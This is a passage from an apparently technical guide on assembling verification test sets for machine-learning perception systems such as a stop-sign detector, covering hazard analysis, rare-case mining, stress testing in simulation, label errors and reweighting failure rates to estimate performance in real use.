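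The chest-drain study is good evidence for this argument because the radiologist found the problem by going through errors on an ordinary test set, not one built around drains. The study also shows how easily test data can be typical of something other than the intended use. The X-rays came from hospital records in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. A hospital that wanted to detect new cases would probably see far more patients without one. Test data sampled from that use would have lowered the model's average score, so the weakness would have been harder to overlook.

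The main practical difficulty with typical data is that a sample measures risk in use only if it follows the real operational profile. Frankl and colleagues observe that even a crude approximation of a profile takes considerable effort. The profile may also change when the car is sold in another region. Results reported separately for each condition are less affected by this problem.

### Why many testers use both

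Random and targeted data have different enough weaknesses that a team can gain a lot by splitting its budget between them. Suppose the team can afford 10,000 images at equal cost and the detector's overall miss rate is 2.8%. It can estimate this rate to within about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 random images, and to within about 0.5 points with 5,000. The other 5,000 images are enough to test 16 rare conditions with 299 images each. If they were random instead, they would include only about five examples of a condition that makes up 0.1% of use. Targeted images usually cost more than random ones, which reduces this advantage, but the difference would have to be very large to remove it.

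Each set can also improve the other. Errors on the typical set may suggest a condition that the team had not listed, and the team can then collect enough new cases to measure performance in that condition. This requires labels that identify the conditions. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) accordingly recommends that teams mark out relevant subsets within their test data. If the detector often fails on the hard set's dense fog cases, the team needs a careful estimate of how common dense fog is. It should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined failure rate would not describe real use or any particular condition.

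## How are cases found that are hard but realistic?

A team needs a list of conditions that might make the model fail, such as fog, before it can look for examples of each. The conditions can come from systematic analysis, experts, accident records, the failures of earlier systems or recordings of ordinary use. If the team can't record a condition safely, it can simulate the condition or edit existing images. None of these sources guarantees that a case is realistic or that its label is right, so the team has to check both.

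### Analysing how an image can go wrong

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find dangers in a plant before they cause an accident. Experts divide the plant into parts, list each part's parameters, such as pressure, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure", they work out what could raise the pressure and what would happen as a result.

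Zendel and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied this method to computer vision. Instead of a plant, they analysed the path that information takes from a scene to an algorithm's output. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters in total, then paired each parameter with each of 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. For example, "less" applied to the medium's transparency suggests fog, and "part of" applied to an object suggests a sign half hidden by a branch.

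Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the analysis and found 947 possible hazards. This is more than the number of combinations because some combinations have several meanings. Many of the hazards would be easy to overlook. Applying "No" to an object's texture gives a blank surface, on which an algorithm can't tell one point from another. A regular pattern in objects' positions gives a row of identical posts, which an algorithm may confuse with each other. The checklist has since grown to more than 1,000 entries, according to Zendel's thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

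The researchers tried the checklist on stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by matching points in images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task. They rejected 552 and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 hazards in three public datasets commonly used to test stereo algorithms.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
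|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has over eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so collecting more images is a slow way to find new hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources. Each missing entry in the checklist describes a test case that someone could create.

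A list of hazards is useful only if the hazards make images harder for algorithms. To check this, Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazardous areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm misjudged its shift between the two images by more than two pixels. The error rate in the hazardous areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, with an average of about 1.6 over the 18 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

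This is fairly good evidence that experts can predict where an algorithm will struggle. However, the annotators could see the images when they drew the outlines, so they may have favoured areas that looked difficult. None of the six algorithms was a trained neural network, and a network may fail because of something the checklist doesn't include, such as a chest drain, which is not an optical hazard.

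The checklist is also generic, so a team still has to decide which entries matter for its own system. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, adapts HAZOP to the perception of a particular autonomous system. It includes a partial analysis of a road vehicle and explains how the results can inform verification.

### Experts, accidents and earlier systems

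A team can also use the table of dimensions of variability to find hard cases. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each range. This makes sense for fog, since more fog nearly always makes a sign harder to see. It is less clearly right for glare, because the worst angle could lie in the middle of the range, so the team should also test some intermediate angles.

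Paterson and colleagues ask domain experts which combinations of conditions trouble human drivers or have troubled autonomous systems already in use, because looking at each extreme alone doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. One example is a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The experts can reduce the 1,728 possible combinations to a few dozen that need a proper sample.

Accident records show which situations have hurt someone. Recordings of accidents are scarce, but *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents a dataset of real traffic accidents from roadside sensors. A roadside camera films a crash from a different angle than a camera in one of the cars, so such recordings may be more useful for recreating accidents than as test images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe another dataset, Adver-City, whose makers used written accident reports to recreate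 dangerous road layouts in a simulator, then added glare and heavy fog.

Many accidents involving human drivers have causes that don't affect a detector, such as tiredness or alcohol, so the failures of earlier automated systems are probably a better guide to what the next one will get wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which manufacturers flag mistakes made on the road, correct the labels, retrain the model and release it again. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a separate model to flag poor driving in a record of more than 100 million autonomous miles. A verification team can also use such failures, but only those that the developers have not trained on.

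### Mining records of ordinary driving

A company with a large fleet can search its recordings for rare events instead of waiting for an accident. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched Waymo's driving logs using selection rules for categories such as construction, cyclists and debris. A scene qualifies, for example, if a cyclist loses control nearby or a pedestrian crosses where bad weather or an obstruction makes them hard to see. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original distance. The published dataset contains 4,021 such scenes.

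The rules rely on software that labels the objects in each recording and tracks their movements. If that software misses a cyclist, no rule about cyclists can select the scene, so rule-based mining could miss the objects that are hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by also picking some scenes by hand and using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for unusual objects.

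*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to rate more than 100,000 half-minute clips from the logs of Motional, a self-driving car company, on a scale from 1 to 10. The central rule was that something unusual had to change the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, yield or change lane. An unusual object that was merely in view, such as a circus tent beside the road, was not enough. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips. The experts didn't review lower-scoring clips, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many hard clips Gemini rated too low.

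Most of the chosen clips are only moderately hard. Of the final set, 81.3% scored 5 or 6, which means the car had to adjust but was not close to a collision. Only 0.4%, about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10.

The rule suits nuReasoning's purpose of training and testing models that explain their driving, but it would be risky for verification. Gemini is instructed to give a lower score when a critical object doesn't influence the car. If a car fails to notice a pedestrian and drives on at the same speed, the pedestrian hasn't influenced it, so the rule could discard a serious failure. A verification team would do better to ask whether the car *should* have reacted.

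Rarity is a weaker criterion than either of these. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a set of 1,000 driving scenarios, many of them selected for bad weather, road closures or accidents. It also counts night driving as a rare event because 88% of the scenarios took place in daylight. That figure describes this set of scenarios and is weak evidence of how often cars drive at night or how hard night driving is for them.

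### Searching for failures in a simulator

Recordings contain only events that have happened. Testers can use a simulator to search safely for failures that nobody has seen yet. They need a measure of failure, such as the distance between two aircraft, and a program, called an optimiser, that adjusts the simulated conditions until a failure occurs.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in the search for hard cases: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. These methods treat the system as a black box, so testers don't need to know how it works inside. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) explains the mathematics and the algorithms, along with methods for formal proof and for monitoring a system in use.

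An optimiser that looks for any failure can return an absurd one, in which a dozen unlikely things go wrong at once. In a complicated environment, designers can't eliminate every failure, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* argues that they therefore need to know which failures are most likely. The method of that name searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Let x_t be the random disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, and let s_t be the state of the simulation. The search then looks for the sequence x₁, …, x_T that

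- maximises Σ log p(x_t | s_t), summed over the steps t = 1 to T
- subject to the simulation ending in a failure.

Here p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance in that state. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best sequence is the most likely path to failure. Suppose a simulated stop-sign detector fails either in dense fog, with probability 0.001, or when a truck hides part of the sign (0.01) while the sun is low (0.05). If the truck and the sun are independent, the second failure has a probability of 0.0005. Its score is ln 0.01 + ln 0.05 ≈ −7.6, which is lower than the score for fog, ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9, so the search should return fog.

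The best-known application is to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports tests of several prototypes that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied during development. The tests searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contained models of the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. The optimiser controlled these indirectly, by choosing the starting numbers, or seeds, for the simulator's random number generators. It learned by trial and error which seeds led to likely near-collisions.

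The testers ran the search on encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, which helps to separate new weaknesses from situations that neither system can handle. They analysed the near-collisions that the search found and reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess the risk. A list of these near-collisions doesn't show how often they would happen, but *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) shows how to estimate a failure probability by reweighting the results of such a search.

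In this method, "most likely" means most likely according to the simulator, whose probabilities someone has to estimate. An optimiser will also find faults in the simulator that make the system fail. If simulated fog hides signs that a real camera could still capture, the search may keep producing failures in that fog. Testers should try to reproduce at least some of the failures with real recordings before adding them to the verification data.

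### Making cases that nobody has recorded

Altering existing images, for example by adding fog as Paterson and colleagues suggest, keeps most of each image real. A simulator can instead produce the whole scene and supply exact labels, because it contains the position of every object. More recently, developers have started to use video generators such as Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as learned simulators. Because these generators learn from recordings, they may be least reliable for the rare events that testers most want them to produce.

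How convincing a synthetic case needs to be depends on what the model responds to. Fog is a good example because its main effect follows a simple law. Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own, and both effects grow with distance. In the standard model, a pixel has the brightness

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The value t is the share of the contrast that remains.

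Suppose visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance. A stop sign 80 metres away keeps about 9% of its contrast, and one 20 metres away keeps about 55%. If an editor covers the whole image with a uniform grey layer thick enough for the distant sign, the near sign becomes far too faint, and the detector may fail on an image that no real fog would produce. To add fog realistically, the team needs the distance to everything in the image.

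To check the artificial fog, the team can photograph one street in clear air and again in fog, add artificial fog to the clear photograph, and compare it with the foggy one. It can also compare the detector's performance on real and artificial fog of the same density. If the detector misses 40% of the signs in 299 real images but only 15% in the artificial ones, the artificial fog is too easy and would overstate the detector's performance. Equal miss rates are more reassuring, but the team should also check that the detector misses the same sorts of sign, since two different weaknesses can produce the same rate.

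These checks require some real examples. There are almost none of a child running in front of a fast car, so the team can only check parts of the scene separately. It might compare simulated children with real children filmed from a parked car, and simulated motion blur with real blur at speed. These comparisons don't show whether the combination is realistic, and the team should state this in the safety case.

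### Could it happen, and what should the system do?

The team can test whether a case is realistic, whatever its source, by asking whether the input could occur in the operating domain and what the system should do if it did. The case belongs in the verification data only if the answer to the first question is clearly yes and the second has a clear answer.

A stop sign in fog on a British road is a realistic test case if the operating domain includes fog, and the detector should still report the sign. In very thick fog, however, the image may contain no trace of the sign, so no detector could find it. The car should then slow down or stop relying on its camera. Such an image is a fair test of the car, but it would be unfair to count the detector's failure to report the sign as a missed detection.

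Automatic tools often suggest cases that need this kind of check. The software that Sahu and Carlan used can propose combinations missing from a dataset, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They filter these suggestions by how likely the combination is in real life and how hard it would be to obtain.

Arbitrary changes to pixels usually produce unrealistic cases. Researchers can calculate a tiny change to an image, invisible to a person, that makes a model mistake a stop sign for something else. The correct answer is still obvious because the sign hasn't changed, but weather or an ordinary camera fault is unlikely to produce that exact pattern. A similar problem affects mathematical proofs that small changes to the input can't alter a model's output. Paterson and colleagues argue that such proofs are convenient, but the changes they cover may lack the real-world meaning on which safety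 depends.

Whether a changed image is realistic depends on what caused the change. Graffiti on a sign is realistic, and so is random speckle if the camera produces it in the dark. A deliberate attack on the camera's signal could also occur, but how often depends on the attacker's aims, so it probably belongs in a security assessment with its own assumptions.

### Why hard cases need better labels

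Instruments and people tend to make mistakes on the same images as the model. In KITTI, a laser scanner measured the true distances, but reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces caused problems for both the scanner and the stereo algorithms. The scanner supplied a true distance for 45.7% of all pixels but only 37.4% of those in the hazardous areas, which mattered most for the test.

Automatic labelling is also less dependable on difficult scenes. Huang and colleagues had Gemini explain each driving decision and assess the alternatives, and human experts then reviewed both. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the explanations and 76.11% of the assessments. They corrected the errors and excluded cases they could not resolve. The review improves the labels, but the exclusions may remove some of the hardest cases.

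The same project shows how a label can depend on the behaviour under test. Gemini was told to treat the path the car actually took as correct and to interpret the scene in a way that justified it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations don't identify the best possible action. In verification, this method could label a dangerous manoeuvre as correct. Xu and colleagues used a safer method for part of their data: experts rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. This also allows for scenes with more than one acceptable response.

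Selecting cases by failure can greatly increase the share of wrong labels, even when few labels are wrong to begin with. Suppose that 10,000 images each have two possible answers, that 1% of the labels are wrong, and that the model independently gives the wrong answer on 1% of the images. The model then appears to fail on 99 images where it is right and the label is wrong, and on 99 where it is wrong and the label is right. On one further image both are wrong, so they agree and the test records a success. If a team builds its hard set from the 198 apparent failures, half of the labels in that set will be wrong, compared with 1% in the original data.

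The problem gets worse as models improve. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong and the model errs on a share m of the images, the share of apparent failures that are really labelling errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)].

If e is 1%, this is about 8% for a model that errs on 10% of images and 91% for one that errs on 0.1%.

The obvious remedy is to relabel the apparent failures, which in this example means 198 images instead of 10,000. The labelers should not see the model's answer, which might influence them. They should also relabel a sample of the apparent successes. If they check only the failures, every correction raises the model's score, and cases where the label and the model share a mistake stay hidden. Such cases are likely to be more common than calculated, because label errors and model errors are seldom independent.

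### Cases that are hard for only one model

Selecting cases that a particular model gets wrong also makes the test unfair to that model, and the cases may be easy for another model that is no better overall. Bowman and Dahl raise this objection to language-model tests in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021).

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 1,000 signs in a collection of 50,000, and 200 of the misses are shared. If a team builds a test from A's misses, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, and the scores are reversed if the team uses B's misses instead. The detectors perform equally well on the full collection, so the difference comes entirely from how the team chose the cases.

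Phang and colleagues found evidence of this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered language tests to remove examples that a chosen model found easy. The ranking of other models on the remaining examples could depend heavily on which model they used as the filter. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, as expected from the calculation about label errors.

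Verification usually tests one model against a fixed threshold, so fairness between competitors matters less than in a ranking. The danger for safety is that the test may be too easy. If a team builds its hard set from the failures of last year's detector, a new detector may pass nearly all of it and still fail on other images that the old one handled well. In the example, B scores 80% on A's misses, so the test finds 200 of B's failures and leaves out the other 800. Old failures are still worth keeping because they show whether a known problem has returned, but the set needs other hard cases too.

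One remedy is to select the images that any of several models misses. Combining the misses of A and B gives 1,800 images, of which each detector misses 1,000. A third detector not used in the selection would still have an advantage, so the team should ideally select with several models and exclude the one under test. Even then, models trained on similar data may share weaknesses that go unnoticed because the models succeed on the same cases.

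The other remedy is to choose cases by condition, as with the 299 random cases of dense fog, and keep them whether or not a model fails on them. Many will be easy, so finding each failure takes more images. But the selection favours no particular model, and the same set can be used to test later detectors.

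## What does a score on an unbalanced set say about failures in use?

If the team knows how common each condition is in use, it can turn the failure rates on a set of hard cases into an estimate for the road. The raw score over the whole set is a different number. Suppose that 99% of the cases a detector meets are easy and it fails on 0.1% of them. The other 1% are hard, and it fails on 10% of those. Its failure rate in use is

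0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%.

On a verification set that is half hard, the same detector fails on 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05% of the cases, about 25 times as often as in use. If cars pass a million stop signs a day, applying the raw score to that traffic would predict 50,500 failures a day instead of 1,990.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures a language model will have in use by multiplying the expected number of queries by a failure rate averaged over 90 prompts. This is a first approximation that assumes fixed operating conditions, and it holds only if real prompts are as risky on average as those 90.

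### Weighting each condition by its share of use

Let u_c be the share of use that condition c makes up, n_c the number of test cases from that condition, and f_c the number of those cases on which the model fails. The estimated failure rate in use is

Σ u_c × (f_c / n_c).

If the cases are independent and each group is a fair sample of its condition, the variance of this estimate is

Σ u_c² × m_c(1 − m_c) / n_c,

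where m_c is the true failure rate in condition c. The groups must not overlap, so a team that tests both fog and darkness needs a separate group for fog in the dark.

If the set has 5,000 easy cases with 5 failures and 5,000 hard cases with 500, the weighted estimate is 0.199%, with a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.044 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 cases from use would have a standard error of 0.045 points. The team therefore loses no precision by making half the set hard, and it gets 500 hard failures to study instead of about 10.

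Adding more hard cases would barely improve the estimate, because 99% of the variance comes from the easy group, which has a low failure rate but almost all the weight in the estimate. For a fixed total number of cases, the variance is smallest when n_c is proportional to u_c√(m_c(1 − m_c)), which is called Neyman allocation. Here it gives about 875 hard cases and 9,125 easy ones, with a standard error of 0.034 points. A random sample would need about 16,900 cases to match that. The best set for estimating the overall rate still over-represents hard cases, but far less than a set designed to find failures.

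### When the raw score errs on the safe side

A team that doesn't know the shares u_c can't calculate the weighted estimate, but it may be able to show that the raw failure rate is too high. Suppose hard cases make up a share h of use and a larger share t of the test set, and the model fails on a share d of the hard cases and e of the easy ones. Then

rate on the test set − rate in use = (t − h)(d − e).

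Both brackets are positive if hard cases are over-represented in the set and the model fails on them more often. In the example, the difference is 0.49 × 9.9% = 4.85 percentage points. A model that meets a failure limit on this set would therefore also meet it in use, apart from sampling error.

The argument extends to any number of conditions. Let t_c and u_c be the shares of condition c in the test set and in use, and let m_c be its failure rate. Suppose there is some rate m* such that the test set over-represents every condition with a higher failure rate and under-represents every condition with a lower one. Then (t_c − u_c)(m_c − m*) is zero or positive for every condition. The shares t_c and u_c each add up to one, so the terms in m* cancel in the sum, leaving Σ t_c m_c − Σ u_c m_c. The failure rate on the test set, Σ t_c m_c, is therefore at least the rate in use, Σ u_c m_c.

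This lets a team accept a model without knowing the operational profile exactly, but it does not let them reject one. If the limit is 1%, the detector in the example fails the test at 5.05% but would meet the limit on the road.

### Where the one-sided reading fails

A missing condition can break the argument. Suppose a set is half easy cases, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and half hard cases, with a rate of 0.5%. The raw rate is 0.3%. Now suppose that a condition absent from the set makes up 1% of use and the detector fails in it 60% of the time. Even if all the rest of use is easy, the rate in use is

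0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 60% ≈ 0.70%,

which is more than twice the raw score. The hardest condition has a share of zero in the test set, so it is under-represented however many other hard cases the team adds. To keep the rate in use at or below 0.3%, this condition would have to make up less than about one case in 300. Weighting doesn't help either, since the team has no failure rate to put in the formula. It has to estimate how much of use lies outside the tested conditions.

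The argument also fails if the testers are wrong about what is hard. Developers who expect trouble with fog might train their detector on so much of it that the detector misses 0.5% of signs in fog and 2% in clear air. It would then miss 1.25% of signs on a test set that is half fog, but 1.97% on the road if fog makes up 2% of use. This mistake is fairly easy to catch by comparing the results for each condition, but it is harder to catch when the unexpected failures come from a small group hidden among the easy cases.

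The proof covers only scores that average over the cases, such as a failure rate. It doesn't cover precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, because precision depends on how common the target is. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the frames that contain a stop sign and raises a false alarm in 1% of those that don't. If half the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005) ≈ 99%. If only 1 in 100 of the frames seen in use contains a sign, its precision falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) ≈ 48%.

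This matters for the stop-sign detector, which must reach an average precision of 0.90. A team that collects hard images of stop signs will probably have a sign in nearly every image, which leaves few chances for false alarms. Recall on this set can therefore be lower than in real use, while precision can be higher. It is safer to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each condition, since neither depends on how common signs are. The team can then calculate the precision in use as rπ / (rπ + a(1 − π)), where r is the recall, a is the false-alarm rate per frame without a sign, and π is the share of frames in use that contain a sign.

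### Weighting individual cases

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual cases instead of groups. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting case x in use and q(x) the probability that the team's procedure selects it. The team draws n cases from q and estimates the failure rate as

(1/n) × Σ z_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where z_i is 1 if the model fails on case x_i and 0 otherwise. In the half-hard set, each hard case appears 50 times as often as in use, so a hard failure counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. An easy failure counts as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98.

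The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out at the true rate over many repetitions, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure could happen in use. An absent condition violates this requirement. The ideal procedure would select only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, and the estimate would then have no variance. This would require already knowing the answer, but a good guess about where the failures are can achieve some of the reduction in variance.

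A bad guess can make an estimate very inaccurate even when it is formally unbiased. Suppose a model always fails in a condition that makes up 0.1% of use, and only there, but each test has just a one in 100,000 chance of sampling that condition. In 1,000 tests, about 99% of teams would never sample the condition and would estimate a failure rate of zero. The remaining 1% would sample it once, give the failure a weight of 100 and estimate a rate of 10%. The average across teams is correct, but no team's estimate is close to the true 0.1%.

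*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three separate regions of failure, in which a method that adjusts its sampling as it runs can miss the third region, which biases its estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that it is hard to say how much confidence to place in an importance-sampling estimate based on few simulations. A safety case should therefore report the estimate together with the largest importance weights and the number of failures behind it.

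### Selecting likely failures from a pool of real inputs

Companies often have plenty of recordings from use but can't afford to label them all. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposes a method, DeepEST, for choosing which ones to label in order to find many failures and still estimate the failure rate in use without bias.

DeepEST needs a signal that suggests which images the model will get wrong, such as low confidence in its answer or a large distance from the training images. It selects the first image at random. For each later pick, it uses the signal with probability 0.8 and picks at random with probability 0.2. When it uses the signal and has already found a suspicious image, it favours images the model seems likely to get wrong. The random picks give every image some chance of selection. After each pick, DeepEST estimates the number of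 failures in the whole pool by dividing the newest result by the probability of that pick and adding the number of failures found earlier. The final estimate is the average over all the steps.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the method on five combinations of image classifier and dataset, each with 10,000 test images. For each combination, they selected 200 images and repeated this 30 times. The table compares random selection with two versions of DeepEST, one guided by confidence alone and the other by confidence and distance. "Error" is the mean squared error of the estimated accuracy, relative to that of random selection.

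| Classifier and data | Failures in the pool | Found: random | Found: confidence | Found: both clues | Error: confidence | Error: both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, digits | 95 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 132 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CN12, 10 kinds of object | 1,934 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, 10 kinds of object | 641 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
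| VGG16, 100 kinds of object | 2,952 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The version guided by confidence found the most failures in all five cases, between 2.3 and 24 times as many as random selection, but its accuracy estimate was always less precise than the one from random selection. The version with both clues found fewer failures and gave the better estimate in three of the five. These error ratios are rough because there were only 30 repetitions, but the conflict between finding failures and measuring how often they occur is clear enough.

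The loss of precision comes from failures that the clue did not predict. An image that DeepEST would select only by a random pick has a chance of about 0.2 in 10,000 of being selected at each step. If the model fails on that image, dividing by this small chance moves the final estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, whereas one failure in a random sample of 200 moves the estimate by 0.5 points.

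Random selection can overestimate accuracy when failures are rare. For the most accurate classifier, 18 of the 30 small random samples contained no failures, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100%, when the true accuracy was 99.05%.

Three years later, the same researchers compared eight methods in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024). They tested the methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles, in 33,000 runs that each used 50 to 800 labelled images. The methods differ mainly in how they use the clue. Stratified sampling sorts the pool into ten groups by the clue, samples each group at random and weights the results by group size, as in the formula for condition groups. Unequal-probability sampling makes each image's chance of selection proportional to the clue, then divides each failure by that chance.

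When confidence was the clue, samples of 200 labelled digit images contained on average 14.6 failures with random selection, 38.4 with stratified sampling, 69.8 with unequal probabilities and 80.5 with DeepEST. The order was nearly reversed when the methods were ranked by the precision of their estimates. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, and DeepEST in none. Unequal-probability sampling gave one of the best compromises between finding failures and estimating precisely. A two-stage version of it was unstable, and its estimates jumped whenever the model failed on an image that the clue had marked as safe. In some cases the two-stage version's error was smallest with only 50 or 100 images, although it should fall with more data.

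Stratified sampling looks like the best of these methods for judging whether a model meets its requirement. It also resembles what a verification team already does when it tests each condition separately. The evidence is limited because the classifiers in this comparison had accuracies between 57% and 95%, far below what a safety requirement would usually set. All the methods also rely on the pool being representative of use, so they can't correct for conditions that nobody recorded.

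Later work suggests that the choice of clue depends on the task. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models that classify computer code, for instance by whether it contains a security flaw. Only some of the earlier findings carried over. Measures of the model's uncertainty helped to find failures early, while measures based on its internal representation of the input gave more reliable estimates of accuracy. Performance varied a good deal between tasks and models, so a team should test a clue on its own labelled data before relying on it.

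Results from other models can also help predict which test cases a new model is likely to fail. One baseline in *ProEval* (2026) selects cases using simple predictors trained on the results of 11 models, then applies weights to correct for the uneven selection. This partly answers the objection that selecting cases by one model's failures is unfair to that model. The selection may still favour some models, but the weights remove the bias from the estimated failure rate as long as every case had a chance of being selected.

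### Estimating crash rates in simulated traffic

Importance sampling is most useful for the rarest failures. Feng, Sun and colleagues used it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes. They built a simulation of ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers, then trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Because they knew the probability of each manoeuvre in ordinary traffic (p) and in the more dangerous traffic (q), they could weight every crash by p/q.

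Crashes are so rare that most time steps in a simulation are of no use for training the surrounding cars. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the time steps in which no crash was near, more than 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest.

In the basic experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway in each test. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests in hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, where it crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million. The weighted estimate from the hostile traffic agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took about 91,000 tests in hostile traffic. In ordinary traffic it took 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

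The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks while feeding its computer virtual traffic. Their crash estimate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

The comparison with ordinary traffic is a good but not very precise check on the method. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, or about 37 crashes at the reported rate. That is enough to reveal an error of a factor of two but probably not one of 20%. Such an error can arise from the way the surrounding cars are trained. In an earlier scheme, they learned from traffic that they were already making more hostile. The crash rate rose during training, but the final estimate was too low.

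Errors in the simulation of ordinary traffic also carry over into the estimate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the weights are wrong, and more tests won't correct them. The study varied the movements of other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather, so the crash rate doesn't measure the risk of crashing in fog.

More recently, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods, one of them Adaptive Stress Testing, to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Both methods found rare failures where random simulation found none. This is evidence that the methods can find failures in real products, but it does not show that they measure the failure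 rate correctly.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer. It draws answers from a distribution that makes harmful ones more likely, then reweights them. This accounts for the randomness in a model's answers to a given prompt, but a rate for the whole system would still depend on which prompts people send.

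### When the operational profile is unknown

The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on the shares u_c, which are often guesses for a new product. The simplest remedy is to recalculate the estimate for a range of shares. If u is the share of hard cases in the first example, the failure rate in use is 0.1% + 9.9% × u. It is 0.15% if hard cases make up 0.5% of use, and 0.60% if they make up 5%. It reaches a limit of 0.3% when they make up about 2%. The team can then claim that the detector meets the limit as long as hard cases make up no more than 2% of use, and can check the actual share after release.

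The estimate should also allow for sampling error. With 5 failures in 5,000 easy cases and 500 in 5,000 hard ones, the joint 95% upper confidence bounds on the failure rates are about 0.23% and 10.9%. Weighted by 99% and 1%, these bounds give an overall rate of 0.34%. The detector would exceed the 0.3% limit on this stricter reading, even though the best estimate is 0.199%.

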